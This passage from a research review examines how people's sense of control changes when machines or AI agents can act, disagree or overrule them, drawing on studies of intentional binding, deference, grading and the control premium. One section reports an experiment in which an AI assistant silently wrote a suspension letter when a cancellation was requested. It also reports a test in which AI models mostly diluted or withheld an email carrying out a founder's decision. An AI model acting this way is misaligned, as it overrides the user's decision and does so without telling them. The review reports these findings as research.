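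Bobby was a simple program that acted on 30% of trials, and only once the circle was nearly full size. A tone sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour after a delay. After each trial, participants held down a key for as long as they thought the delay had lasted, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. Le and colleagues analysed only the trials on which participants, rather than Bobby, had stopped the circle.

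The first experiment had 123 participants after exclusions, and the second had 102. The second added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act. In the table, a lower ratio of estimated to actual delay means stronger binding.

| Condition | Control, first experiment | Ratio, first experiment | Control, second experiment | Ratio, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 0.98 | 71.6 | 0.89 |
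| Bobby watching | – | – | 69.7 | 0.87 |
| Bobby able to act | 63.5 | 0.91 | 62.0 | 0.84 |

When Bobby could act, people reported less control but showed stronger binding than when they played alone. When Bobby only watched, neither measure differed significantly from playing alone. The fall in reported control is well supported, because it appeared in both experiments and depended on Bobby's ability to act. The change in binding is less certain, because binding in the second experiment did not differ significantly between when Bobby only watched and when Bobby could act. A small effect of having Bobby on the screen therefore remains possible.

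People may have been right to report less control, because Bobby would still stop the circle on 30% of trials if they did nothing. Their press therefore decided whether the circle turned red on only 70% of trials, compared with 100% when they played alone. Their ratings of control fell by less, about 5 points in one experiment and 10 in the other. Le and colleagues favour an explanation from earlier work with human partners, in which thinking about what a partner might do makes it harder to decide whether to act.

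Researchers disagree about whether a partner must seem to have intentions to reduce people's sense of control. *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in a similar task with a balloon, reported control fell about as much beside a robot as beside a person, but did not fall beside a mechanical pump. But the thesis *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners* reports that control ratings fell whether the researchers described the partner as a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. Le and colleagues also found no correlation between either measure and people's general tendency to see human qualities in machines. If the thesis is right, making software seem less human may not protect people's sense of control.

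### What binding might be measuring

Automation lowered control ratings and weakened binding in the aircraft task. Bobby also lowered control ratings but strengthened binding. The autopilot performed part of the participant's action, whereas Bobby left the action intact and could only act before the participant did.

Le told PsyPost that stronger binding may help people distinguish their own actions from a partner's (Dolan, *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, 2026). This would fit the aircraft results, because the autopilot's role was fixed within each block and participants always knew who had pressed the button. Bobby's occasional interventions made it more useful to keep track of who had acted.

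Some evidence suggests that distinguishing oneself from a partner affects the sense of agency. In *Self-other distinction modulates the sense of self-agency during joint actions*, people reported less agency when acting with a partner than when acting alone, whether the two coordinated their actions or acted in sequence. Binding disappeared in the coordination task but remained in the sequential one. However, in *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, binding fell sharply when people shared a task with a servomotor, a simple motorised device, and in Obhi and Hall's experiment it disappeared with a computer partner. Both machine results contradict the idea that a machine that can act always strengthens binding by making people keep track of their own actions.

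The effort explanation covers more of the evidence. Participants had less to do as the autopilot took over, more to check when an assistant was unreliable, and perhaps more to watch for when Bobby could step in. Binding changed in the expected direction in all three cases. But none of the three experiments measured effort directly, and it isn't obvious why pressing an arrow that a system has marked should take more effort than choosing one.

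It is also unsettled whether binding mainly reflects an inference about cause and effect. Le and colleagues cite a study that found similar binding for voluntary and involuntary movements, and a more recent one that contradicts it. A compromise is that binding can still indicate agency if researchers compare conditions with the same causal links. Berberian's three levels with a button press nearly meet that requirement, since the press always engaged the manoeuvre. Binding still weakened, so beliefs about causation are unlikely to explain it fully.

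Ratings and binding can also differ without any machine partner. Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, found evidence of this in a task where people's actions only sometimes produced an outcome. Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019), in *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, studied how earlier experience of control affects people's response to a virtual hand. The hand first matched their movements either always or never, and then half the time.

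After a short break, both ratings and binding indicated that half control seemed like less to people who were used to full control. Without the break, the effect on binding did not reverse, but the effect on ratings did, so people who had just had full control rated half control higher than did people who had just had none. A designer's ratings after losing half the votes might likewise depend on whether they had been winning before and whether the team had paused in between.

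Given these disagreements, control ratings are a better guide than binding to how people feel about being overruled, despite their own weaknesses.

### Whether bad outcomes weaken binding

People often report less control after a loss, but intentional binding doesn't reliably weaken as well. Le and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Yoshie and Haggard as evidence that people's sense of agency is weaker for predictable bad outcomes than for predictable good ones. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* found that outcome valence influenced the effect of voluntary action on an implicit measure, while ratings depended only on whether the action was voluntary. If only ratings were prone to self-serving bias, one would expect the opposite pattern.

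Caspar and colleagues found no overall effect of harm on binding in either experiment. In the group that could take money, agents gave slightly shorter estimates when they harmed the victim (352 milliseconds) than when they didn't (375). But agents profited from harming the victim, so this doesn't show how people respond to their own losses. Binding weakened more after causing harm in agents with more empathy, which suggests that an average can hide differences in what people count as bad.

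The experiments with machines can't show whether the outcome affects people's sense of agency when a machine can overrule them. In the dot-cloud task, participants learned whether they had succeeded only after they had estimated the delay, and in the task with Bobby, every outcome was a loss of some size. The joystick task is more informative because success changed the effect of automation on binding, but it had no machine that could decide against the person.

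Brain recordings don't resolve the disagreement either. The N1 is a brain response that occurs about a tenth of a second after a sound. Wen and colleagues describe studies in which it was smaller when people felt they had caused the event. Caspar and colleagues, however, found that the N1 to a tone was larger after a free choice than after an order. They point out that their tones came too late for the usual dampening of self-produced sounds. A smaller N1 could therefore indicate more agency in one experiment and less in another.

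### When partners want different things

Bobby and the participants had the same goal of stopping the circle. In *Me and we*, van der Wel (2015) used 48 pairs of people to study what happens when partners have different goals. Each pair steered a dot to one of two targets, with one person controlling its horizontal movement and the other its vertical movement. Before each trial, both partners privately entered their preferred target. Afterwards, they rated their control from 1 to 10.

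On some trials, the positions of the targets meant that only one person could choose between them. If the targets were at the top left and top right, for example, the horizontal controller decided and the vertical controller could only help by moving the dot up. Control ratings were about half a point lower when the two had preferred different targets than when they had agreed. Ratings were lower for both deciders and followers, and followers did not report significantly less control than deciders.

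The decider's lower rating is strange, because the decider always reached the target they wanted and couldn't know that the follower had preferred the other one. Van der Wel interprets the lack of a difference between roles as evidence that people judged control at the level of the pair. A reluctant follower might also have moved slightly differently in a way the decider could sense. Van der Wel adjusted for completion time and movement smoothness, but these measures may not capture every sign of reluctance.

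On other trials, the targets lay on a diagonal, so neither person had the deciding role. If they wanted different targets, they found out only when the dot went the wrong way, and one had to give in. The person who gave in rated their control about 1.6 points lower than the one who won. They also reported less control than followers who missed their preferred target because their partner had the deciding role. The winner felt fully in control but thought the performance was worse than on trials without a struggle.

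Both the person who gave in and the disappointed follower ended up at a target they hadn't chosen. If loss of control came only from a mismatch between intention and result, both would have felt it equally, so having to give way during the action seems to matter in itself. Van der Wel recommends settling roles beforehand when one partner will need to lead.

These pairs were human, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to machines. A driver who feels a lane-keeping system pull against the steering wheel resembles the person who gives in during the movement, while someone who knows the software makes the final decision resembles the follower. An outvoted designer falls between the two, because nobody knows in advance who will win, but the team members don't struggle over the change as they make it.

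### Slower reactions and reversed choices

Sharing control can affect what people do as well as how they feel. In *Shared control impairs cognitive control*, Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues (2025) tested how quickly people can stop an action that has become inappropriate. Participants shared control with an AI system that often, but not always, stopped for them. They were significantly slower to stop than people usually are without an AI, even on trials when the AI did not intervene.

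This slowing could happen because people rely on the AI, or because they hesitate while working out whether it will act. Le and colleagues give a similar hesitation explanation for lower control ratings, but Bissett and colleagues measured stopping, not felt control. In a partly automated car, slower stopping would also reduce the driver's actual control, even if the machine never overruled the driver, because a driver who brakes late can change less of what happens.

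Of these experiments, the one in *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control* comes closest to a machine reversing a choice that a person has already made. Participants wore a sensor glove, with their own hand hidden, and moved a finger to make a visible robot hand press a key and produce a tone. After they had learned which robot movement and which tone to expect, the robot sometimes pressed the other key. The effect of an unexpected tone on their sense of agency depended on whether the robot had made the expected movement. People therefore seem to consider what happens between their action and its result, not just the result.

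The robot's wrong movement may have seemed more like a fault than a decision, because participants believed they controlled the hand. The paper also discusses whether they treated the movement as a distraction. By contrast, when a ball-tracking system overturns a line judge's call, the judge knows that the system assessed the same ball and produced a different result. To study that situation, researchers would need to record people's decisions and have a machine visibly replace some of them, both correctly and incorrectly.

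## When people yield to machines and when they resist

People can usually still refuse to follow a machine that disagrees with them. Experiments on such disagreements rarely involve overruling, but they show how often people give up their own judgement when nothing forces them to. People may yield because they believe the machine is right, because they feel pressure to agree, or because they don't notice that its judgement has replaced theirs.

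These reasons should lead to different behaviour later. People who believed the machine should give the same answer when they are alone. People who gave in to pressure should return to their own answer once the pressure stops, and they are the most likely to have felt submissive. People who didn't notice the change should object as soon as somebody points it out. Few experiments check for these differences, so researchers mostly infer the reasons from what people say afterwards.

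### Trusting a robot that guesses

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people played a simulated drone operation. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

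The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It agreed or disagreed at random. In the first experiment, students met the robot either in person or as a projection. The second took place online with three kinds of virtual robot.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
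| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Correct before hearing from the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement in the second experiment, people did worse than if they had tossed a coin. It might seem that they should have become suspicious of a robot that disagreed half the time. But suppose a person is right with probability *p* and a robot is right with probability *a*, independently. Then

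P(they disagree) = *p*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.5, the result is 0.5 for any value of *a*, so someone who thinks they are guessing would expect even a perfect robot to disagree with them half the time. Participants never learned whether they had been right, and their initial confidence averaged only about 55 on a 0–100 scale, so many had little reason to doubt the robot.

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people yielded at least partly because they thought the robot was competent. Those who rated it more intelligent changed their answers more often. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own 2.85. But they gave these ratings after the task, so people who had repeatedly deferred to the robot might have called it intelligent to justify doing so.

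A comparison between the virtual robots is better evidence against social pressure as the main reason people yielded. People changed their answer 67.9% of the time when a talking humanoid with facial expressions disagreed, and 65.1% of the time when a machine disagreed by displaying text. If they had mainly wanted to avoid conflict with the robot, they should have changed their answer much less often in response to the text.

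In the first experiment, people who switched to the robot's answer were about as unsure afterwards (48 out of 100) as before (49). The researchers asked about confidence and about the robot's qualities, but report no measure of whether people felt controlled.

People may also assume that a machine is better even after being told it isn't. *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell* (Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues, 2024) reports the perceptual task described earlier, in which the 14 participants could switch to their partner's answer. According to PsyPost, they switched more often when they thought their equally good partner was a machine. Their confidence predicted switching almost three times as strongly as whether they had been right. Judging by PsyPost's account, this experiment didn't measure felt submission either.

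### Borrowing the machine's confidence

A machine can change how sure people are of their own judgement, as well as changing their answers as in the drone task. This happened in *As Confidence Aligns*, where 270 participants each made 40 income predictions before working with an AI, 40 with it and 40 afterwards. The AI was right 80% of the time and expressed an average confidence of 80.4%.

While people worked with the AI, their confidence moved 0.42 standard deviations closer to the AI's. When they worked alone again, it was still 0.30 standard deviations closer than at the start. Half the participants learned after each prediction whether it had been correct. Their confidence moved less towards the AI's, and the remaining shift was no longer statistically significant once they worked alone again.

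Participants' confidence moved closer to the AI's, and the change lasted after the AI was gone, which is hard to explain by pressure alone. The change is not a sign of submissiveness either, because it mostly made participants surer of themselves, though their accuracy stayed at about 64%. Even while working with the AI, 245 of the 270 participants were less confident than it was.

This experiment is also one of the few in which a machine could overrule a person. In one group, the AI's prediction was always final; in another, the more confident of the two decided; and in a third, the AI only gave advice. The shift in confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, so there is no sign that keeping the final decision protected people from it. Where the more confident party decided, the shift could change who had control, because a person who became more confident would win more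 disagreements without predicting any better. The researchers did not measure how much control people felt they had.

In the group that received advice, people who first disagreed with the AI adopted its answer at least 62% of the time. The rate was similar in the drone experiments, even though this AI was much more accurate than the participants and the drone robot was guessing. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but people's willingness to switch may depend more on how good they assume a machine is than on how good it actually is.

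### Leaving a harsh grade alone

People in the drone task could not check the robot's answer. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested what experts do when they can. In the study, 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10, with a checklist that marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the grade to an AI system or a human colleague, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

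When the first grade was too harsh, teachers missed the fair grade by an average of 1.58 points if they thought an AI had set the first grade and 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had. The AI label added an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%, to this error after adjustment for differences between teachers. The label made no significant difference when the first grade was too lenient.

The harsh grade was off by 3 points. On average, teachers corrected about half of that error, whoever they thought had made it. They corrected somewhat less when the grade was labeled as coming from an AI.

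The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of its effect to perceived ability, because teachers who thought the grader was able left more of the harsh grade in place. But teachers rated the AI system as less able than the colleague, even when its grade was harsh, so belief in its ability doesn't easily explain why they deferred to it more. They also rated ability after grading, when they already knew whether they had followed the recommendation. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*) that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant.

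Social pressure is an unlikely explanation, because an AI system, unlike a colleague, can't take offence at being corrected. Some teachers may have looked less carefully at the checklist when they saw the AI label, or assumed that a strict machine was applying an official standard. The survey measured how fair and responsible the grader seemed to teachers, but not how much control they felt they had.

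### Disagreeing with several agents at once

Social psychologists distinguish informational influence, where others' opinions shape people's beliefs by serving as evidence, from normative influence, where people feel pressure to meet others' expectations. Either could grow as more agents disagree with a person.

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The agents presented the same content regardless of their number. People reported more social pressure with several agents than with one, and their opinions moved further towards the agents'. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and they led more people to reject the arguments and shift their opinions the other way.

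Felt pressure is closer to felt submission than anything the drone or grading experiments measured, but the two differ because people can feel pressure and still resist it. The result does not show that pressure caused the change of opinion. Hearing the same view from three agents may also have made it seem better supported, even though agents built on the same data are hardly independent.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, varied how many agents disagreed with a person. Each of the 127 participants considered one factual claim and one question of values. For each, they gave an opinion and a confidence rating, then discussed it with three agents over four rounds. In one group, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. In another, one disagreed and two were supportive. In the third, one disagreed at first,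 and the others joined it in the third and fourth rounds.

On the factual claim, a united majority changed opinions fastest and furthest, with a change 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger than when disagreement spread gradually. The majority also raised people's confidence sooner than a lone dissenter did. When disagreement spread gradually, confidence rose later but ended 0.77 standard deviations higher than with a lone dissenter. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

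This suggests that belief mattered more than pressure, because other people's agreement is better evidence about a fact than about one's own values. However, the opinion figures measure only the size of the change, so moving away from the agents counts as much as moving towards them. When the researchers took direction into account, the overall effect of the majority narrowly missed statistical significance.

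Individual responses to a united majority also varied. Of the 41 people who faced one on the factual claim, Lee and Lee classified 10 as moving towards the agents and 7 as hardening their original opinion. The other 24 went back and forth. Participants who found the agents repetitive or scripted often suspected coordinated pressure and reported reactance, so pressure may work best when people don't recognise it.

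According to the full account from UNIST, participants also rated how far they had complied and how far they had truly reconsidered. These ratings help distinguish yielding to pressure from changing one's mind, but neither measures whether people felt in control. An outvoted bridge designer faces a similar consensus among agents, but the agents' choice prevails even if the designer's opinion never changes.

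### Sending a letter the machine changed

An experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* comes closer to overruling, because a machine carried out a different decision from the one people had made. The 360 participants played investors with $10,000 in a start-up. They first worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging others to invest. When the leading investor then pulled out most of its money, they all chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement saying so and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

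The researchers had scripted the assistant's response. For 60 participants, it wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it. The whole letter appeared in the chat, but nothing marked the change. Participants could send it, hold it or request changes, and anyone who pointed out that it should cancel the investment received a correct version. Forty-five sent the suspension letter, seven sent a cancellation letter and eight sent nothing.

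In other groups, the assistant wrote the right letter at once or questioned the decision first. The last column of the table shows what people said their final intention was when asked later.

| What the assistant did | Participants | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Later said they intended suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 60 | 88% | 0% | 43% |
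| Questioned the decision, citing the person's earlier reasons | 62 | 47% | 0% | 65% |
| Questioned the decision without citing them | 60 | 55% | 0% | 57% |
| Asked permission to give its view | 61 | 61% | 0% | 57% |
| Openly opposed the decision | 57 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Wrote a suspension letter | 60 | 12% | 75% | 70% |

Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 later said that they intended suspension and 11 said cancellation. These answers are weak evidence that the 34 had changed their minds or that the 11 had failed to notice the switch, because many answers also contradicted the letters sent in the group that received the right letter. In that group, 26 people said that they intended suspension, but only seven had sent nothing, so at least 19 of the 26 must have sent a cancellation letter.

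Participants may not have cared much about the decision either. Everyone chose to withdraw, which suggests the scenario left little choice. Someone with no money at stake might read the suspension letter, notice the difference and decide the letter was good enough.

In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap the result of a person's choice and see whether the person objects. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* found that many people who seemed not to notice had noticed and kept quiet. People who had been unsure of their choice were less likely to report a swap during the experiment, but this link disappeared when the researchers asked afterwards.

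It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that many people sent the wrong letter without noticing. The paper acknowledges that its data don't show what participants understood when they pressed send. Asking them immediately afterwards what their letter said would have helped.

The switch is plausible. In a separate test, six AI models talked with a simulated founder about a company's plan to sell shares to the public. The founder then decided against the plan and asked for an email to the board. The models carried out the decision in just nine of 90 responses. In 36, they wrote an email that only paused or delayed the plan, and in 45 they withheld the email.

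A machine's influence can also be hard to notice because it builds up slowly, with no single step that overrules anyone. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that AI agents with no special role could shift the conventions groups settled on, through many small adjustments that each made sense at the time.

Warnings may help people notice errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with the help of a biased AI system. Of those who had received a warning, 93% later said they had detected errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. However, spotting some errors is easier than catching a particular one before acting on it. People who followed the bad advice more also tended to find it more helpful.

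### Losing control without feeling it

If any participants mistook the suspension letter for a cancellation letter, they lost control over their letter's effect, but nothing happened that could have made them feel that loss. This is a problem for any theory that predicts people will feel a loss of control just because it has occurred.

The comparator model avoids the problem because it depends on what people perceive. Someone who intended to cancel and believes they did finds no mismatch, so the model predicts an intact sense of agency. Reactance likewise requires people to believe that something threatens their freedom. Both theories explain how people respond to a loss of control they have detected, but neither gives a reason to expect that they will detect it.

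The ratings in the letter experiment fit this view, though they don't test it directly. On a seven-point scale, people who received the switched letter gave the assistant an average of 2.57 for questioning their decision and 2.37 for trying to change their mind. People whose assistant obeyed gave it 2.52 and 2.57. When the assistant openly raised the matter, average ratings ranged from 4.02 to 5.00 for questioning their decision and from 3.90 to 4.60 for trying to change their mind.

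People thus noticed the most interference from assistants that left the decision with them, while the assistant that replaced their decision seemed no more intrusive than one that obeyed. Anyone who repeated the instruction to an assistant that left them the decision got the right letter immediately, and every letter they sent was a cancellation.

None of these questions covered feelings of control or submission. Participants rated their confidence in the decision, and the group averages, from 68.9 to 76.0 out of 100, did not differ significantly. Having participants rate their sense of control before and after they learned about the switch would be a much better test. If ratings fell only after they learned about it, surveys of people who work with AI systems could miss the cases in which people have lost the most control.

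This problem is smaller in teams that vote, because people can see from the count that they were outvoted. It is larger when people decide and a machine carries out the decision.

### Holding out and pushing back

The clearest difference between people who yielded to the drone robot and people who held out was their initial confidence. In both experiments, those who kept their answer after a disagreement had started with an average confidence of about 66, compared with about 50 for those who changed it. Those who kept their answer still became less confident after the disagreement, by 8 to 9 points.

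The subject of the decision may also matter. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, people who received advice from a robot often questioned its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the robot blindly. The drone participants also believed they were simulating life-and-death decisions, but their robot gave advice about what an image had shown, which people may think a machine can judge well. However, written explanations are a limited guide to behaviour. The Greek teachers also expressed doubts about AI, but many still left its harsh grade partly in place.

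People can resist by putting in extra effort. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, teams of three flew a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One teammate steered left and right, one up and down, and one controlled the speed. The researchers compared 10 teams of three people with 12 teams in which two people flew with "Alice", supposedly an advanced AI system. An experimenter who was expert at the task secretly played Alice, controlling the speed and speaking through a voice changer.

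People with the apparent AI teammate, Alice, used their controls more, and their teams did worse. Alice pressed the controls about as often as a human in the same role. Alice's teams did about as well as the others on the easiest rings but fell behind on the harder ones. People in Alice's teams also talked less and had wider pupils, which suggests that they were more aroused.

The paper infers that participants needed to assert control, but it didn't ask them about this need. Its questionnaires covered Alice's leadership, helpfulness and trustworthiness. The extra presses also couldn't take control back from Alice, since neither participant could change the speed. Participants may have been trying to make up for what they saw as Alice's poor flying.

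Some explanations have nothing to do with control. The researchers counted each press once, however long it lasted, so people who tapped their controls would score higher than people who held them down. An expert may also have flown at speeds that required more steering. And the researchers ran all the human teams in one phase and Alice's teams in another, so they did not assign people to the two kinds of team at random.

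Distrust doesn't explain the pattern well. Trust in Alice rose over the three sessions, and by the last one, people rated Alice's helpfulness and leadership about as highly as those of a human in the same role. They still pressed their controls more often in every session than people in human teams did, and their teams passed through fewer rings.

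## What people give up to keep the last word

People who resist a machine may think they know better, or they may want to decide for themselves even if the machine would decide better. Economists separate these motives by measuring how much expected payoff people will give up to keep control. People who knowingly give some up must value something about deciding besides the money it earns them.

The control premium is what people give up in expected payoff to keep a decision in their own hands. Suppose someone can keep a bet that is worth 9 on average, or delegate it and expect 10. A person who keeps the bet pays a premium of

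(10 − 9)/10 = 10%.

Both values have to be the person's own estimates. Someone who overrates their skill and thinks their own bet is worth 11 also ends up with 9 on average, but they are misjudging the odds rather than knowingly giving something up for control. A single choice also shows only the minimum a person would give up, since the same person might have kept a bet worth 8.

### What people pay when the alternative is another person

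In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether a $20 prize would depend on their own answer to a question from their quiz or on a partner's answer to a question from the partner's quiz. Before choosing, they looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would get it right. Someone who gave themselves a 45% chance and their partner a 50% chance was choosing between bets worth $9 and $10, as in the example above.

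By their own estimates, participants would have earned the most by betting on themselves in 56.4% of the choices, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from these bets.

Most people paid nothing for control, however. In an earlier version of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) identified 69 participants whose choices followed a consistent rule. Of these, 18 gave up expected winnings to bet on themselves, six did so to bet on their partner, and 45 always took the bet they thought better. The 18 who paid for control were willing to give up an average of about $3 on a bet worth about $8. But when participants' estimates of the two bets' chances of winning differed by more than 20 percentage points, nearly everyone took the better bet. If people treat machines the same way, an AI system that is only slightly better than they are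 will meet much more resistance than one that is far better.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) studied people who held the right to make a decision and could delegate it to another player. Participants stated the minimum effort the other player would have to put in for them to delegate, which was the point where keeping the decision and delegating it were equally attractive. The same people then valued the payoffs from each option as plain lotteries, with no decision attached. Someone who cares only about money should value the two lotteries equally. If the lottery based on delegation is worth more to them, the difference is the extra money it took to make up for losing the decision. A large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them.

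Neither experiment involved a machine, and nobody in the quiz was overruled, because participants hadn't yet answered the questions they were betting on.

A premium also doesn't show what people are paying for. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that people want to be the author of a result, and cites other work in which people disliked having anyone else affect their payoff. A designer who wants authorship loses it whether AI agents or colleagues outvote her. But if she mainly dislikes interference, she may mind being outvoted by two AI agents less than by two colleagues, since software may not seem to be meddling. A small influence on the result may also be enough to give people authorship. The same paper describes research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people were unwilling to use an algorithm that predicted far better than they did unless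 they could have a small effect on its predictions.

### Trading control for better results

In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) measured how much people value control by varying how much they earned for ceding a decision to an algorithm. Information about the algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it, even when ceding control cost more than trusting their own assessment. They still used it too little, which may be because they were willing to give up earnings to keep control, or because they continued to doubt the algorithm.

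In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) tested how people weigh control against better results. Participants compared a human expert with an algorithm. Each either left the final say to the participant or carried out its decision automatically, and each promised either a high or a low benefit. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

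In the first experiment, 211 people imagined investing part of their income at an expected return of 3% or 21%. In the second, 210 people had £1 of real money to invest, and those with the final say could confirm or abort the purchase. In the third, 210 people imagined using a dating service whose matches were 75% or 95% accurate. The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but these samples add up to 631. The table shows how far preferences moved towards the algorithm when it offered more.

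| Experiment | Algorithm offers the higher benefit | Algorithm leaves the person the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | +2.4 points | +0.5 points |
| Investment of £1 | +2.0 points | No significant effect |
| Imagined dating service | +1.3 points | +1.7 points |

People cared a great deal about the return when investing and little, if at all, about having the final say, but when dating they cared more about the final say than about a 20-point gain in accuracy. This fits earlier research, described in *Ruled by robots* (2024), in which people seemed willing to hand analytical tasks to an algorithm but reluctant to hand over social ones.

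The dating result isn't a pure control premium, though, because the final say also has practical value. Someone who can turn down an unappealing match suffers less from an inaccurate service. The investors had no information they could use to improve on the recommendation, so a veto was of little use to them.

The investment results also depend on the size of the benefit. A return of 21% is seven times a return of 3%, and few people would turn that down to keep a veto. If the choice had been between 10% and 11%, the final say might have mattered more, as it did for close calls in the quiz. Only the second experiment used real money, and the stake was just £1, so it's unclear whether people choosing a real date would insist on the final say as firmly as they did when imagining the choice.

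Schaap and colleagues found no significant preference for the human or the algorithm in either investment experiment, and only a slight preference for the human in the dating one. Having the final say also mattered to people about as much with the human expert as with the algorithm. People therefore seem to mind handing a decision to a machine about as much as handing it to a person, at least when they know as much about one as the other.

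### Partners that take instructions

People can also control how a machine does its share of the work. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) had 116 people play a cooking game with an AI partner. The two chefs put onions in a pot, then plate and deliver the soup, and participants earned a bonus for each dish. With one version of the partner, participants could encourage or discourage two of its behaviours before each round, delivering dishes and putting onions in pots. A second version had fixed settings that participants could see, and a third had hidden settings.

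After three rounds with each version of the partner, participants chose one for a final round, and most chose the one they could direct. They also rated it more effective and more enjoyable than the version whose settings they could see but not change, though no more predictable. McDonald and Gonzalez adjusted statistically for the score, so the preference doesn't simply reflect better results. But the adjustment can't account for everything the score leaves out, such as how often the partner got in the way.

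Participants may have given up some of their bonus to get the kind of partner they wanted. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a wish for a predictable partner. But participants had only three rounds to try out the controls, so some probably didn't know which settings scored best.

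In an early study of mixed human-robot assembly teams, Matthew Gombolay and colleagues (2015) found that workers were content to let a robot allocate the tasks. This is compatible with McDonald and Gonzalez's result, though it seems to point the other way. The robot made the team more efficient, so workers got something in return for their authority, whereas McDonald and Gonzalez asked what people prefer once the score is taken into account. People may also care less about allocating tasks than about a judgement they have already formed, and if a worker doesn't mind who fetches which part, the robot isn't overruling a decision.

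Giving people control has a drawback if the machine doesn't comply. In the cooking game, participants rated a partner lower when they thought it hadn't followed its settings, especially if they had chosen those settings themselves.

### When a system ignores the input it asked for

Many systems ask people for corrections without giving them any authority. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, ran three experiments in which people's corrections changed nothing.

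In the first, 107 people checked a system that marked human faces in photographs and was right 80% of the time. The researchers told some of them that the system would learn from their feedback after each round, and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly updated. They told the others that their responses were for quality control. The system never learned anything, and believing that it did made no significant difference to how accurate people thought it was or how much they trusted it.

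The kind of feedback mattered slightly more. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew new ones. Those who made corrections were more likely to think the system had got worse, perhaps because fixing an error makes it easier to remember. According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment.

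The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants could change the list of words that the system treated as most relevant. The amount of feedback they gave made no significant difference, and participants in every group thought the system was improving when it wasn't.

These participants didn't know that the system was ignoring them. In the first experiment, those who had been told that it would learn gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7 to the statement that it used their feedback correctly. Like the investors who sent a letter that the AI assistant had changed, they had less influence than they believed. The results show how readily people believe that a system is using their input, but they offer little evidence of how it feels to be ignored.

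People react more strongly when they can tell that their input has been ignored. Honeycutt and colleagues describe research on human teams in which members trusted a decision less if the team leader had ignored their input. They also cite a study in which people were more frustrated when they felt their feedback wasn't changing an intelligent system than when they couldn't give any.

This seems to conflict with the finding that students who spoke too late to influence their work goal still judged the procedure fairer than students who had no say. Expectations may explain the difference. People who are asked for corrections expect the system to use them, while the students could see that their goal was already set. Voters expect only that their vote will count, even if they lose. An outvoted bridge designer therefore has little reason to feel ignored at first, but that could change once the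 designer notices that the two agents always vote together.

### What people say in surveys

Surveys address the much broader question of whether people want machines to make certain decisions at all. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and 1,488 in mid-2023, after it. Respondents said how seven kinds of decision should be made, including loans, medical diagnoses, job interviews and the release of prisoners. The table gives averages across the seven, excluding people who answered "I don't know".

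| Who should decide | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A human without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A human with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
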